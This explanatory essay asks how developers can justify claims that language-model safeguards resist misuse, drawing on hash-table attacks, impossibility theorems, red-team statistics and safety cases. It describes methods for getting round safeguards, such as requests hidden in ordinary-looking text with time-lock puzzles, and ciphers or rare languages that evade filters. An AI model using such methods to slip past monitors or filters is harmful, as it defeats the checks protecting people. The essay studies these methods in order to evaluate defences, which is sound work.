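A proof can cover any number of inputs if it relies on how the system is built. Suppose a bank lets a language model request payments, and a few lines of ordinary code reject any request above £50 unless an employee approves it. If that code is correct and the model has no other way to pay, no prompt can cause an unapproved payment above £50. The proof doesn't get harder as the number of possible prompts grows, because it doesn't depend on how the model behaves. Nobody knows how to write similarly simple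 code to enforce a rule against dangerous advice.

### How chosen inputs slowed hash tables and quicksort

Programmers have already replaced a guarantee for typical inputs with one that covers every input in hash tables, a much simpler setting. A hash table stores items in numbered buckets, and a function computes each item's bucket number from its name. If 90,000 names spread evenly over 90,000 buckets, storing one more takes a step or two. If they all land in the same bucket, the program has to compare each new name with every name already there, so storing n names takes about n²/2 comparisons, or about 4 billion for 90,000 names. With b buckets and random names, the probability that all n share a bucket is (1/b)^(n − 1), which is small enough to ignore.

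In *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, Crosby and Wallach (2003) showed how much somebody can slow a program by choosing the names it stores. In half an hour of computer time, they found 46 short strings that the hash function of Perl 5.6.1, a version of a common programming language, turned into zero. Because the function works through a string from left to right, strings joined end to end also gave zero. Joining them in threes produced 46³ = 97,336 colliding names. Perl 5.6.1 took 6,506 seconds to store 90,000 of these, but less than 2 seconds for names designed to collide in Perl 5.8.0. Perl 5.8.0 was slow on the names designed for it and fast on those designed for 5.6.1. Crosby and Wallach also attacked Bro, a program that watches a network for intruders. With less traffic than a dial-up modem can carry, they made it drop up to 71% of its packets.

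Their attack needs a hash function that is fixed and known to the attacker, so they proposed making it neither. In universal hashing, a method from 1979, the program draws a secret key at random when it starts, and the key selects one function h from a large family. For any two different names M and M', the family satisfies

Pr over the choice of key [h(M) = h(M')] ≤ u,

where u is a small constant. This has the same form as the worst-case claim, with pairs of names in place of prompts. An attacker can send any names he likes. As long as he doesn't know the key, each new name collides on average with at most n × u of the n names already stored. In Crosby and Wallach's tests, such functions ran about as fast as Perl's own.

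Quicksort puts a list in order by picking one item, the pivot, splitting the rest into smaller and larger items, and repeating this on both parts. When the pivots fall near the middle, sorting 4,096 items takes tens of thousands of comparisons. When every pivot is the smallest item left, it takes about 4,096²/2, or 8.4 million. research!rsc's *Killing Quicksort* (2008) points out that the usual speed depends on randomness either in the input or in the algorithm's own decisions, and that most versions of quicksort make no random decisions. A program that picks its pivots at random has a short expected running time on any list fixed in advance, so the list no longer needs to be random.

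McIlroy (1999), in *A Killer Adversary for Quicksort*, got around this by not fixing the list in advance. His program answers each comparison quicksort makes and assigns an item a value only when an answer requires it, always so that the pivot comes out smaller than almost every other item. Random pivots don't help because the list is built in response to the algorithm's choices. The OpenBSD operating system's test program *antiqsort.c* records 8,388,649 comparisons for quicksort with random pivots on 4,096 items under this attack. Heapsort, which uses no randomness and has a good worst case, needed only 48,233. Introsort, which starts as quicksort and switches to heapsort when its splits become too lopsided, needed 151,580.

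McIlroy's adversary has to answer the sort's comparisons itself, which someone who only uploads a file can't do. If he saved the list it produced and sorted it again with new random pivots, the run would almost certainly be fast. Randomising the algorithm therefore gives a guarantee against people who choose inputs without seeing the random choices, which covers most attacks on a sorting program.

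These repairs were possible because slowness has an exact measure, the number of comparisons, and the algorithms are short enough for a mathematician to reason about every input at once. The repairs also preserve correctness, since a new key changes which names collide but not the correct result, and the program can fall back on heapsort, which sorts the list just as well.

A language model has none of these advantages. Choosing a new secret key changes which inputs cause failures, but a model's random choice of words doesn't, so a jailbreak that has worked once often works again. A developer could imitate a secret key by assigning each user one of several models at random, but many jailbreaks work on more than one model. A chat assistant can fall back on refusing, but then honest users don't get the answers they wanted.

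### Narrower sets of inputs

Image recognition researchers faced the same problem of size and made X smaller. They start with one photograph and let the attacker change each pixel by at most 8 steps on the usual 0 to 255 brightness scale. The claim is that every image in this set gets the same label as the original.

A simple example shows how a proof can cover the whole set. Suppose a program multiplies each pixel value, scaled to run from 0 to 1, by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and labels the image a cat if the total is above zero. If the absolute values of the weights add up to 40 and an attacker can change each pixel by at most 8/255, the total can change by at most 40 × 8/255, or about 1.25. A photograph with a total of 3 therefore stays a cat under any allowed change, but one with a total of 1 might not. Neural networks are far harder to analyse, but certified defences provide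 proofs of this kind for them.

The guarantee applies to one photograph at a time. If a certified defence covers 60 of 100 test photographs, its estimated coverage is 60% for photographs drawn from the same distribution as the test set. An attacker who can pick the photograph will start from one of the other 40. The definition considers the worst case around each starting photograph, but it still relies on a distribution to choose those photographs.

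Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, objected that most papers on such defences studied "toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern. They distinguished five cases by what a real attacker is free to do. The jailbreak example in the last row of the table is newer than their paper.

| What the attacker may send | Who chooses the starting point | Example |
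|---|---|---|
| A change that no person could detect | Chance | A photograph with slightly altered pixels |
| Any change that keeps the content | Chance | A pirated boxing match, cropped or refilmed from a television |
| Any input that looks genuine to a person | The attacker | An advert that carries a hidden command to a voice assistant |
| Any input with a required payload | The attacker | Malware that must still run |
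| Anything at all | The attacker | A jailbreak typed into a chat assistant |

People who watch a pirated boxing match want to see the fight and don't mind an odd border round the picture. The pirate therefore has no reason to keep his changes invisible, and a guarantee that covers only invisible changes gives the broadcaster little protection. Widening the set of changes a guarantee covers brings it closer to a real attack but makes it harder to prove.

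Gilmer and colleagues also considered whether the attacker or the defender moves first. If the attacker must choose a method before the defender builds the model, and the method doesn't depend on that model, the attacker's inputs come from a fixed distribution. The defender can collect samples and train on them, so a distribution-based definition works. If the defender moves first, as a company does when it sells a chat assistant, the attacker can fit inputs to the finished model, and the defender has no fixed distribution to learn.

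Text has no agreed equivalent of the small pixel change. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper that appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, trace this to a difference in what counts as failure. An image classifier fails if it calls a cat a dog, so an attack is interesting only if the picture still shows a cat, and limiting pixel changes is a rough way to ensure that. A chat assistant fails if it gives a forbidden answer, whatever the prompt. Attackers therefore gain nothing by staying close to an original prompt, and a guarantee for all prompts within three words of it would leave almost every attack possible. They can use role play, a very long conversation or a string of nonsense, and if they have a copy of the model they can retrain it.

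A test for forbidden outputs is just as hard to define. Rando and colleagues describe how researchers first looked for particular phrases in the answer and now mostly ask another language model to judge it. This is circular, because one model's judgments then define another model's failures. A defence that filters answers with a model similar to the judge can score almost perfectly and still let through the harmful answers that the judge misses. Non-experts also struggle to tell whether bomb-making instructions would work. The paper concludes that there is "little hope" of principled defences while both the goal and the attack space remain undefined. It is a position paper, and its strongest evidence is that the field has largely failed to solve even the pixel problem, where both are defined.

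Proofs do exist for narrower questions about text, such as BEAVER's bounds on a model's answers to a single prompt.

### Impossibility theorems and their assumptions

Some researchers have tried to prove that a claim that covers every prompt must be false for language models. Their theorems depend on different assumptions, and each leaves cases where such a claim could still be true.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text:

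P = α × P₋ + (1 − α) × P₊.

P₋ is the badly behaved source, P₊ is the well-behaved one, and α is the weight on P₋ before any prompt. Every sentence has a score between −1 and +1 for some behaviour, such as politeness. The theorem requires α to be above zero and P₋ to have an average score of at most γ, a negative number, whatever the prompt. The two sources must also be distinguishable, meaning that for sentences written by P₋, the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probability under P₋ to their probability under P₊ must average at least β.

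The attacker's prompt consists of sentences of the kind that P₋ would write. As the model reads them, the bad source becomes a better explanation of the text so far. By Bayes' rule, each sentence adds about β to the logarithm of the odds in favour of P₋. Those odds start at roughly α to 1, so the bad source takes over after about ln(1/α)/β sentences. The exact theorem states that a prompt of

(ln(1/α) + ln(1/r) + ln 4) / β

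sentences is enough to bring the model's average score to within r of γ.

For models in the Llama family, Wolf and colleagues estimated ln(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. If ln(1/α) is 20, the weight of the bad source is about 2 in a billion. With β = 5 and r = 0.1, the formula gives 4.7, so five sentences suffice. If further training made the bad source a thousand times rarer, the attacker would need only 1.4 more sentences. This explains how a behaviour can be too rare for any sampling test to find and still be easy to bring out. A developer who samples 1,000 replies and sends only the best one also adds only about 1.4 sentences to the attack, because the protection grows with the logarithm of the number of replies.

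Nobody knows how to separate a real model into such sources, so the researchers used a stand-in for P₋, a copy of Llama 2 13B trained to behave badly. Sentences from the copy made the original model behave badly after about three sentences, close to what the theory predicted. This is evidence for the mechanism in one model from 2023. The theorem doesn't apply if training removes the behaviour completely, which would make α zero, and it assumes that no separate filter checks the prompt or the reply. The researchers note that capping prompt length is a possible defence in theory, but given their estimates, the cap would have to be a few sentences, too short for many ordinary questions.

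In Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, a prompt has two parts. The concept is what the user wants to know, and the query is the way he asks. The attacker may change only the query. For each harmful concept, the model has a list of possible answers, some harmful and some safe, and the theorem assumes that safety training makes the harmful ones unlikely without removing them from the list. A jailbreak is a query that raises the total probability of the harmful answers above a small threshold. The attacker can shift the model's answer probabilities by a limited distance towards them. The theorem then puts his chance of having a jailbreak at no less than

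1 − g × (1 − Φ(a)),

where Φ(a) is the share of a normal curve that lies below a. The number a grows as the harmful answers on the list become more numerous and as the attacker can shift the probabilities further. The number g measures how heavily training has concentrated models in the part of the safe region that the attacker can't reach, compared with an even spread over all possible answer probabilities.

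If Φ(a) is 0.999 and g is 1, the attacker has a jailbreak with probability at least 99.9%. The bound falls to 50% if g is 500, and to zero once g reaches 1,000. Safety training is meant to concentrate models in safe regions, so g could be very large, and Su and colleagues don't measure it for a real model. They also assume that the attacker can shift the probabilities, which is much of what we would want to find out. Their results are less pessimistic than their title. They changed the training objective to steer the model towards safe answers to harmful prompts, and average attack success on HarmBench fell from 42% under the standard method to 37%.

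Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, cover the separate filters that Wolf and colleagues left out. Their theorem applies to filters that do less computation than the model and have no access to its internals. It uses a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic problem that is quick to set and slow to solve. The setter picks two primes, multiplies them to get n, and publishes n with a starting number r. The solution is the result of starting with r and squaring t times in a row, keeping only the remainder after division by n each time. As far as anybody knows, a solver without the primes has to do all t squarings one after another, so extra computers don't help. The setter knows the primes and can use them to take a shortcut.

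With primes 7 and 11, n is 77. Starting from r = 2, the solver squares ten times modulo 77 and gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The setter multiplies 7 − 1 by 11 − 1 to get 60, finds that 2^10 leaves a remainder of 4 on division by 60, and calculates 2^4 = 16 in one short step. With primes hundreds of digits long and t in the billions, the setter still finishes almost at once, while the solver needs a long time.

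The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the solution to a puzzle as the key, then hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in ordinary text. A text generator picks each word partly at random, for example by a coin flip when two words are equally likely. The attacker replaces the coin flips with the bits of the puzzle and the encrypted request. These bits look random to anyone who hasn't solved the puzzle, so the text reads like any other output of that generator. The model recovers the bits from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter with much less time than the model can't solve the puzzle, so it can't tell the prompt from a harmless one.

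The theorem shows that attack prompts don't always look unusual, because a model can exist for which they look ordinary and no filter that does less computation than the model can learn to recognise them. But the researchers built their model to decode hidden messages, and they acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived. The proof doesn't show that any model on sale is like this, and it doesn't apply to a filter that can do as much computation as the model. Developers seldom want such a filter because of its cost, and someone would still have to make sure that the filter was safe.

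Ball and colleagues answer that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often turned into real ones, and cite the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016. Language models have a cruder version of the same weakness. Attackers have written requests in ciphers and in languages with little training data, which a large model may understand better than a small filter. A filter that blocks everything it can't read would stop these attacks, but it would also block honest speakers of those languages.

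Their theorem on output filters needs a stranger assumption, that the harmful content is again locked inside innocent-looking text and only the outside world, which determines whether an output does harm, can unlock it. The theorem doesn't apply if a filter can easily detect that an answer is harmful, as with a plain recipe for a poison.

### Systems that may decline to answer

An assistant that refuses every request never gives a forbidden answer, so a system that is free to decline can always satisfy the worst-case claim. The useful question is how much it has to refuse. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) studies this question for programs that sort inputs into two classes and may abstain. Its guarantee holds even when an adversary with full knowledge of the trained classifier can choose any test inputs.

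Suppose a program has to learn which temperatures are safe for a machine, and the true answer is a single unbroken range. Its training data show that 10° to 20° is safe and that 5° and 30° are not, so the range starts somewhere between 5° and 10° and ends somewhere between 20° and 30°. If the program abstains in those gaps, nobody can choose a temperature that it gets wrong.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, does this for more complicated rules. It receives labelled training examples and a batch of unlabelled inputs to classify, some of which may come from the adversary. It first picks a rule that fits the training examples. Then it looks for a rival rule that also fits them but disagrees with the first on many inputs in the batch. It abstains wherever the two disagree, and repeats the search until it finds no such rival. Few errors remain at the end because the true rule also fits the training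 examples. If the algorithm were still wrong about many inputs in the batch, the true rule would itself be a rival and the search would continue.

The algorithm also handles an attacker who finds one mistake and repeats it. A thousand copies of one misjudged input create a large disagreement that the algorithm can detect, whereas a filter that checks each input separately can't. But the algorithm needs the whole batch before it can run. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running such a check for offensive images once a day and passing the rejected ones to a person. For jailbreaks, a daily check might catch a prompt that a thousand people copied from a forum, but only hours after they got their answers.

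The mathematics allows more errors than a safety engineer would like. Let d be the VC dimension of the set of possible rules, a measure of how flexible they are, equal to 2 for a single range of temperatures. With n training examples and a batch of n inputs, both the share of errors in the batch and the share of honest inputs on which the program abstains are, with 95% confidence, at most about

√((2d/n) × log₂(2n)).

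For a VC dimension of d = 2 and n = 10,000 examples, the limit is 7.6%, so the adversary could still cause up to 760 errors in the batch. With a million examples, the limit falls to 0.9%. If the rules had a VC dimension of a billion, reaching 0.9% would take about 10^15 labelled examples.

The proof also assumes that each input has one correct label, determined by the input alone. The question about the lethal dose has no such label, because the right response depends on whether a nurse or a poisoner is asking. A developer who wants to make a claim about every input still has to pick one, so the system will either refuse the nurse or answer the poisoner.

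The limit on abstentions holds only for honest inputs that resemble the training data. If the inputs change, the share that the program rejects can rise by as much as the difference between the old and new distributions, and in the worst case the program rejects the whole batch. For a moderate change, the bounded-shift inequality gives a tighter limit. If a developer rejects 1% of honest prompts today and no prompt becomes more than three times as common, the developer can expect to reject at most 3% after the shift.

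The refusals may mainly affect a few groups of people. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using their method where the training data leave out part of the population, citing commercial programs that classified gender from photographs and did badly on darker-skinned faces. A chat assistant with the same gap would most often refuse people who write in a dialect that is rare in its training data.

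## Definitions that state which attackers the system must withstand

Safe makers claim only that a safe will withstand certain attacks. A common American rating, TL-30, means that testers using ordinary hand and power tools failed to open the door in 30 minutes of working time. A shopkeeper whose guard passes every 20 minutes can rely on that rating, but a burglar with explosives and a whole weekend would get in.

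A threat-model-based definition of an operating domain works in the same way. The developer describes the attackers that the system should withstand by their goal, access, knowledge and resources. For a chat assistant, the description might be:

- Goal: instructions for making a nerve agent, complete enough to follow.
- Access: a paid account and the text box, but no copy of the model's parameters.
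- Knowledge: public jailbreaks and school chemistry.
- Resources: $30,000 and six months of spare time.

The developer then picks an amount of effort e and a small probability d, and claims that

Pr[the attacker breaches the system with effort e or less] ≤ d, for every attacker who fits the description.

The attacker may send any prompt, so nobody has to estimate a distribution over prompts. The claim that the system withstands the described attackers can be true even if the failure set F contains many prompts, as long as those attackers are unlikely to find one in time. If the description allowed unlimited resources, the developer would need something close to a worst-case claim. The attacker's access matters just as much, because someone who has the model's parameters can retrain it in private until it stops refusing.

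The developer only has to make dangerous answers hard to get, and doesn't have to tell a nurse from a poisoner. The nurse therefore faces the same difficulty as the poisoner whenever the safeguards block her question.

### Effort in place of time

Reliability engineers describe a component by the probability that it runs for a given time without failing. Littlewood and colleagues kept the mathematics and replaced time with the attacker's effort. Let E be the effort that somebody spends before the next breach. The security function is then

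R(e) = P(E > e),

the probability that the system survives an attack of effort e. If R(200 hours) is 0.9, one attack in ten of that size succeeds. The function describes only how well the system resists. An owner who wants to know how many breaches to expect next year also has to estimate how much effort people will spend on attacking it.

Littlewood and colleagues count money, elapsed time, skill, experience and practice on a different system as effort, along with hours at a keyboard. A bribe, for example, takes no time, and its chance of success depends on its size.

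The simplest security function is exponential, R(e) = exp(−λe), where λ is the attacker's chance of success per unit of effort, which stays the same however long the attacker has already tried. If λ is 1 in 100 per hour, an attacker needs 100 hours on average, and has a 10% chance of succeeding within 10 hours and an 86% chance within 200.

Littlewood and colleagues gave two reasons why attackers might not fit this curve. An attacker tries her most promising ideas first, so her chance of success per hour should fall as she runs out of them. She also learns from her failures, which should raise it. The two effects might roughly cancel, but only data could show that.

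They also left open whether unlimited effort always succeeds. Somebody who guesses four-digit codes must eventually find the right one, so R(e) falls to zero. If a bank's payment limit has no bug and cannot be bypassed, R(e) never falls. Nobody knows which case is closer to a language model's resistance to a particular forbidden request.

Their last open question concerns several attackers at once. If n attackers work independently and share the same λ, the system survives them all with probability

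exp(−λ(e₁ + … + eₙ)),

where eᵢ is the effort of attacker i. A thousand people who spend an hour each are then as dangerous as one person who spends a thousand hours. Littlewood and colleagues call this assumption very naive. Attackers who all try the same obvious ideas will do worse than their total hours suggest, and attackers who swap notes may do better.

### Students attack a university network

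The same research project soon tried to measure effort. Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1993), in *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting*, report a pilot experiment at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg. They invited final-year computer engineering students to attack a network of 22 workstations and a file server while other people continued to use it. Each attacker had an ordinary user's account and had to report the time, resources and rewards of every attempt.

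Thirteen students took part over seven weeks. The most common attack was to restart a workstation in a maintenance mode that gives full control of the machine. All nine students who tried it succeeded, and seven of them went on to take over the server. Four of the six who ran a password-guessing program found passwords. One student recorded other users' keystrokes and collected 28 passwords, including that of the system owner, who barely noticed the experiment.

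The breaches were easy to count, but nobody could reduce the effort to a single number. Some students needed far longer than others for the same attack because they had to read the manuals first. Several left planning time out of their reports. The password program was free to download, so its users benefited from someone else's work, and it could run on all 22 machines while they slept. Leaving a doctored program for another user to run takes little of the attacker's time, and its success depends on what that user does.

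The students' motives also affected the results. Some lost interest after taking over the server, apparently disappointed that it had been so easy. Most of those who came to the final meeting said the prize had not influenced them and that they would have preferred to work in groups, as real attackers often do.

Erland Jonsson's thesis, *A Quantitative Approach to Computer Security from a Dependability Perspective* (1996), draws on two such experiments and divides an attack into three phases. *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997) describes them as a learning phase, a standard phase in which attackers use known methods, and an innovative phase in which they must invent new ones. Jonsson and Olovsson expect few breaches in the learning and innovative phases and many more in the standard phase. Times between breaches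 in the standard phase fitted an exponential distribution, so ordinary reliability methods might apply there.

The thesis more cautiously calls the fit "not improbable", meaning the data did not rule it out. The students were also a narrow sample of attackers. If the result holds for language models, it covers people who work through jailbreaks they have read about, but it would be little help in predicting when somebody will invent a new one.

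### A year of monitoring at a French laboratory

A second way to estimate effort is to calculate it from a system's known weaknesses. Ortalo, Deswarte and Kaâniche, in *Experimenting Quantitative Evaluation Tools for Monitoring Operational Security*, did this daily for 13 months, starting in June 1995, on a network with about 700 users. Their program looked for 13 common kinds of weakness, such as guessable passwords and files that anyone could alter. It then built a graph of who could take over whose account, assigned each step a success rate, and calculated the mean effort an ordinary user would need to gain full control of the system.

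For a single chain of steps, the mean effort is the sum of the steps' 1/λ values. Suppose an intruder can reach the administrator's account through Anna's, with a mean effort of 10 units for the first step and 100 for the second, or 110 in all. Ben then leaves his account as easy to enter as Anna's, but getting from his to the administrator's takes a mean effort of 1,000. The system now has one more weakness, so it should be easier to breach.

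The calculated effort depends on how the intruder behaves. If he remembers every untried option and can turn back, the mean falls slightly, to about 101 units. If he never turns back, he enters Ben's account half the time and has to take the long route, so the mean rises to 555. The same change makes the system look slightly weaker against the first intruder and five times stronger against the second.

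On the real network, a wrong permission on an important start-up file gave nearly every user's account a route to the target. This created so many routes that the program could no longer calculate the effort for the intruder who turns back, while the calculated effort for the other intruder rose.

Ortalo and colleagues sorted the steps into four levels of difficulty, each ten times harder than the last, and admit that they assigned the levels "rather arbitrarily". They wanted to track changes in one system and did not claim to rate it in absolute terms. They could not check the numbers against real attacks, which were too rare, and did not think hiring attackers would validate them, because hired attacks don't necessarily resemble real ones.

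### Attackers written into standards

Several industries have to specify which attackers a system must withstand, even though they have no good way to measure an attacker's effort. They use ordered categories, and a named body decides which category applies.

| Scheme | How it describes the attacker | Who sets the level, and what changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria (security products) | Points for time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access and equipment | The product's security target names the level; laboratories rescore attacks as methods improve |
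| ISO/SAE 21434 (road vehicles) | Feasibility of each attack, from high to very low, often scored on the same five factors | The manufacturer, who repeats the analysis when monitoring finds a new weakness |
| IEC 62443 (industrial control systems) | Four levels, from accidental violation to highly motivated attackers with extensive resources | The plant's owner sets a target for each zone and reassesses it |
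| Design basis threat (US nuclear plants) | A described armed force, with possible help from insiders, vehicle bombs and cyberattack | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by order or regulation |

Under the Common Criteria points, a jailbreak that takes a single expert two weeks would score 8, with 6 points for expertise and 2 for time. Public knowledge, easy access and an ordinary laptop add nothing. To earn even the lowest rating, a product must withstand every attack that scores below 10, so a product open to this jailbreak would fail. If the expert needed five weeks, the attack would score 13, and the product could claim resistance to attackers of "basic" potential. Makers of bank cards often aim for the highest rating, which requires that no workable attack scores below 25.

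An attack's score can also suddenly drop to 0, because once somebody publishes the jailbreak, a layman can use it in an afternoon.

American nuclear regulations make others responsible for attackers beyond the stated threat. They exempt plant operators from defending against attacks by enemies of the United States, which are left to the government. Inspectors test the operators' defences with mock assaults, normally at least once every three years. The Commission made the stated threat more severe in 2003, after the attacks of September 2001, and wrote the changes into its regulations in 2007.

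A definition of the attackers a system must withstand can drift towards those the defender is able to withstand. In 2006 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had revised the threat that nuclear plants must defend against. It found the process generally logical, but criticised the Commission for creating the appearance that it had dropped some weapons from the list because the industry thought them unreasonable to defend against. A language model developer that writes its own threat model has the same temptation, and usually no regulator to stop it from giving in.

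### From red-team hours to a level of risk

*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), proposes a procedure for language models. The developer first states what the safeguards must prevent, preferably with the threat actors and the assumptions behind them. It then lists the safeguards, gathers evidence with help from outside parties, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether all this is enough. The procedure leaves the choice of attacker to the developer. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is still no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work, and outlines "safeguard levels" for different threat actors, much like the levels for industrial plants.

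*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two ways for developers to argue that a model won't cause serious harm through misuse. They can rely on the model's limited abilities, which is called an inability case, or on safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works out a safeguards case for an imaginary developer whose model could help with a large-scale attack.

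Clymer and colleagues define the attacker as a "novice", a person with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. Anyone who spends more than two weeks on the attack counts as making an attempt. The safety case therefore also needs an argument that the model adds no serious risk by helping people who are not novices. Clymer and colleagues leave that argument to expert judgement of the model's abilities.

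The developer writes a set of harmful requests typical of such an attempt and pays a red team to get them answered. For each tester, it plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent getting past the safeguards. The developer records bans but doesn't close the testers' accounts, because they would then spend much of their time opening new ones. Instead, it adds time to the tester's score for each ban. A separate team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks, and experts then adjust that time to account for illegal methods the team isn't allowed to use.

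The developer still has to convert hours into risk. Suppose that novices make a attempts a year and that a success does damage D. Let f(t) be the distribution of the time they are willing to spend and p(t) the chance of success after time t. The yearly risk is

a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

The developer calculates the harm once for a world without its assistant and once for a world with the protected assistant. The difference is the assistant's uplift, the extra harm that it causes. In the formula, safeguards increase the time an attacker needs. If a novice needs r requests answered and could send Q a day to an unprotected assistant, he would need r/Q days. With safeguards he needs r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the number of days the red team took to get r requests through.

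As an invented example, suppose novices make one attempt a year, a successful attempt kills 10,000 people, and safeguards make each day's worth of requests take two and a half days. A 150-day attempt then gets as far as a 60-day attempt would without safeguards.

| Time the novice will spend | Share of attempts | Success without the assistant | Success with the unprotected assistant | Success with safeguards |
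|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 70% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 60 days | 20% | 0.1% | 4% | 0.6% |
| 150 days | 10% | 0.5% | 10% | 4% |
| Expected deaths per year | | 7 | 250 | 52 |

The safeguards cut the uplift from 243 deaths a year to 45. Of the 52 deaths that remain, 40 come from the most patient tenth of novices. The estimate depends heavily on how many people would keep trying for five months, which no red team can measure. Clymer and colleagues would survey threat experts to estimate it. They call their risk model a toy with "highly uncertain parameters" and argue that it is generally more helpful than no model.

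Their safety case also continues after release. The red team keeps looking for jailbreaks, including on forums, and may buy some on black markets. The developer has a month to respond before the estimated risk passes its limit. To check that a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly disabled all the safeguards. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the limit, because novices still needed months to finish an attempt. The argument doesn't work for harms that take only a few days or a few requests, which they leave as an open problem.

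### Measured hours and dollars

Published figures for the effort needed to jailbreak AI models have risen quickly. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. According to Computer Weekly, the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. That is a great improvement, but several hours is about a working day for one expert, and the testers still got past the safeguards of every system they tested.

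In early 2025, Anthropic published tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters trained on a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In those tests, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions about weapons, and none found a universal jailbreak. That prototype refused far too many harmless requests, so Anthropic revised it and opened a new version to the public for a week. During that week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to break it, and four got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

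The earlier run, in which none of 183 people succeeded, had not ruled this out. Its 95% upper bound on each person's chance of success is 1.6%, and at that rate a group of 339 similar people would almost certainly include somebody who succeeds. In early 2026 Anthropic reported a further 1,700 hours of red teaming on a cheaper successor system. No attack got that system to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would.

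Hours are hard to compare between testers, so some researchers estimate the cost of breaking a model's safeguards. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated what it would cost to reliably get each one to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Less than $300 was enough for either Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5, and $24 was enough in the subject where Grok was weakest.

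A floor of $14,000 would not be enough for the safety case that Clymer and colleagues describe, because their novice may have almost $30,000. The floor also holds only for the attacks that FAR.AI ran. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Both reports can be correct, since the jailbreak may have cost more than $14,000 to find or used a method that FAR.AI did not try.

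The price for the strongest model matters less when an attacker can use any model. If Claude refuses to help him, he can pay $24 for the weaker model's help, and the claim about Claude remains true. If a developer includes rival models in the baseline against which it measures its own assistant's uplift, the measured uplift will fall, because a novice could have got the help elsewhere.

### Twelve teams that all fail

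Suppose that a developer hires twelve expert teams, that each spends 200 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, and that all of them fail. Let q be the chance that a team like these succeeds within 200 hours. The chance that all twelve fail is (1 − q)^12. Setting this to 5% gives

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.22.

After 2,400 hours of expert work without a success, the developer can say with 95% confidence only that a similar team would succeed at most 22% of the time. If the true rate were 22% and ten more teams tried, the probability that at least one would succeed is 92%. Lowering the bound to 1% would take 299 teams without a success, or almost 60,000 hours.

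Counting hours instead of teams seems to give the developer more information. If R(e) is exponential, 2,400 hours without a breach put λ at no more than about 3/2,400, or 1 in 800 per hour. A team with 200 hours again has at most a 22% chance. The developer could also say that a person with 20 hours has at most a 2.5% chance, and that a group with 2,000 hours may have up to a 92% chance. These extra figures depend on R(e) being exponential, which the student experiments supported only for known methods. If most teams need 300 hours to understand the safeguards and then break them quickly, a test that stops at 200 hours will miss those breaches.

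The bound also assumes that future attackers resemble the teams. This is the sampling assumption applied to attackers instead of prompts, and it can fail in the same three ways. Real attackers may come from a different population. The teams may not be independent, for example if they all learned their methods from the same few papers. And the population may change, as it does when a new method becomes popular.

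Suppose that 1% of real attackers are specialists who would almost always succeed. Even if the developer drew its twelve teams at random from real attackers, they would include no specialist 89% of the time. In practice nobody can draw such a sample, because there is no list of future poisoners.

Clymer and colleagues have a good reply, which is to hire people who are better than the attackers. If every attacker in the threat model is at most as likely to succeed as the hired teams, the 22% bound applies to those attackers too, even if the teams aren't a fair sample of them. Their red team members have a record of evading safeguards, receive large payments for success, and have at least as much information and money as a novice would. Attackers are therefore easier to handle than prompts, because a developer can reasonably argue that a professional tester is at least as dangerous as a beginner,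 but no prompt can represent all the prompts that nobody has tried.

The reply has two gaps. Clymer and colleagues claim only that the testers are more competent *on average*, so an exceptional novice could still be more competent than the testers. The bound also applies to only one attacker. If a thousand novices each have a 1% chance of success, far below the testers' 22%, at least one will almost certainly succeed.

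### Sharing and cheaper attacks

A successful attack matters more when others can copy it. Littlewood and colleagues defined E as the effort spent up to the first breach through a particular weakness, and noted that many more breaches may then follow with little effort. A published figure of 300 expert hours therefore applies only to the person who finds a jailbreak.

A developer can answer this by claiming less about how much effort a jailbreak takes and more about how quickly the developer fixes it. Clymer and colleagues assume that their developer retrains its filters on newly discovered jailbreaks every 24 hours, pays people to report them, and buys them when the black-market price falls within a novice's reach. The developer can then claim that a shared jailbreak will stop working before many novices can finish an attempt. This is reasonable for harms that take months to carry out, but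 the claim has to include the time before anybody notices the jailbreak, because the developer cannot patch one that a group keeps private.

After release, a system can face far more searchers than any test employed. If 100,000 curious users each spend two minutes looking for failures, they spend more than 3,300 hours in total, more than all twelve teams together. This total overstates the danger because most of them will try the same few ideas, but they will include people no developer would have thought of hiring.

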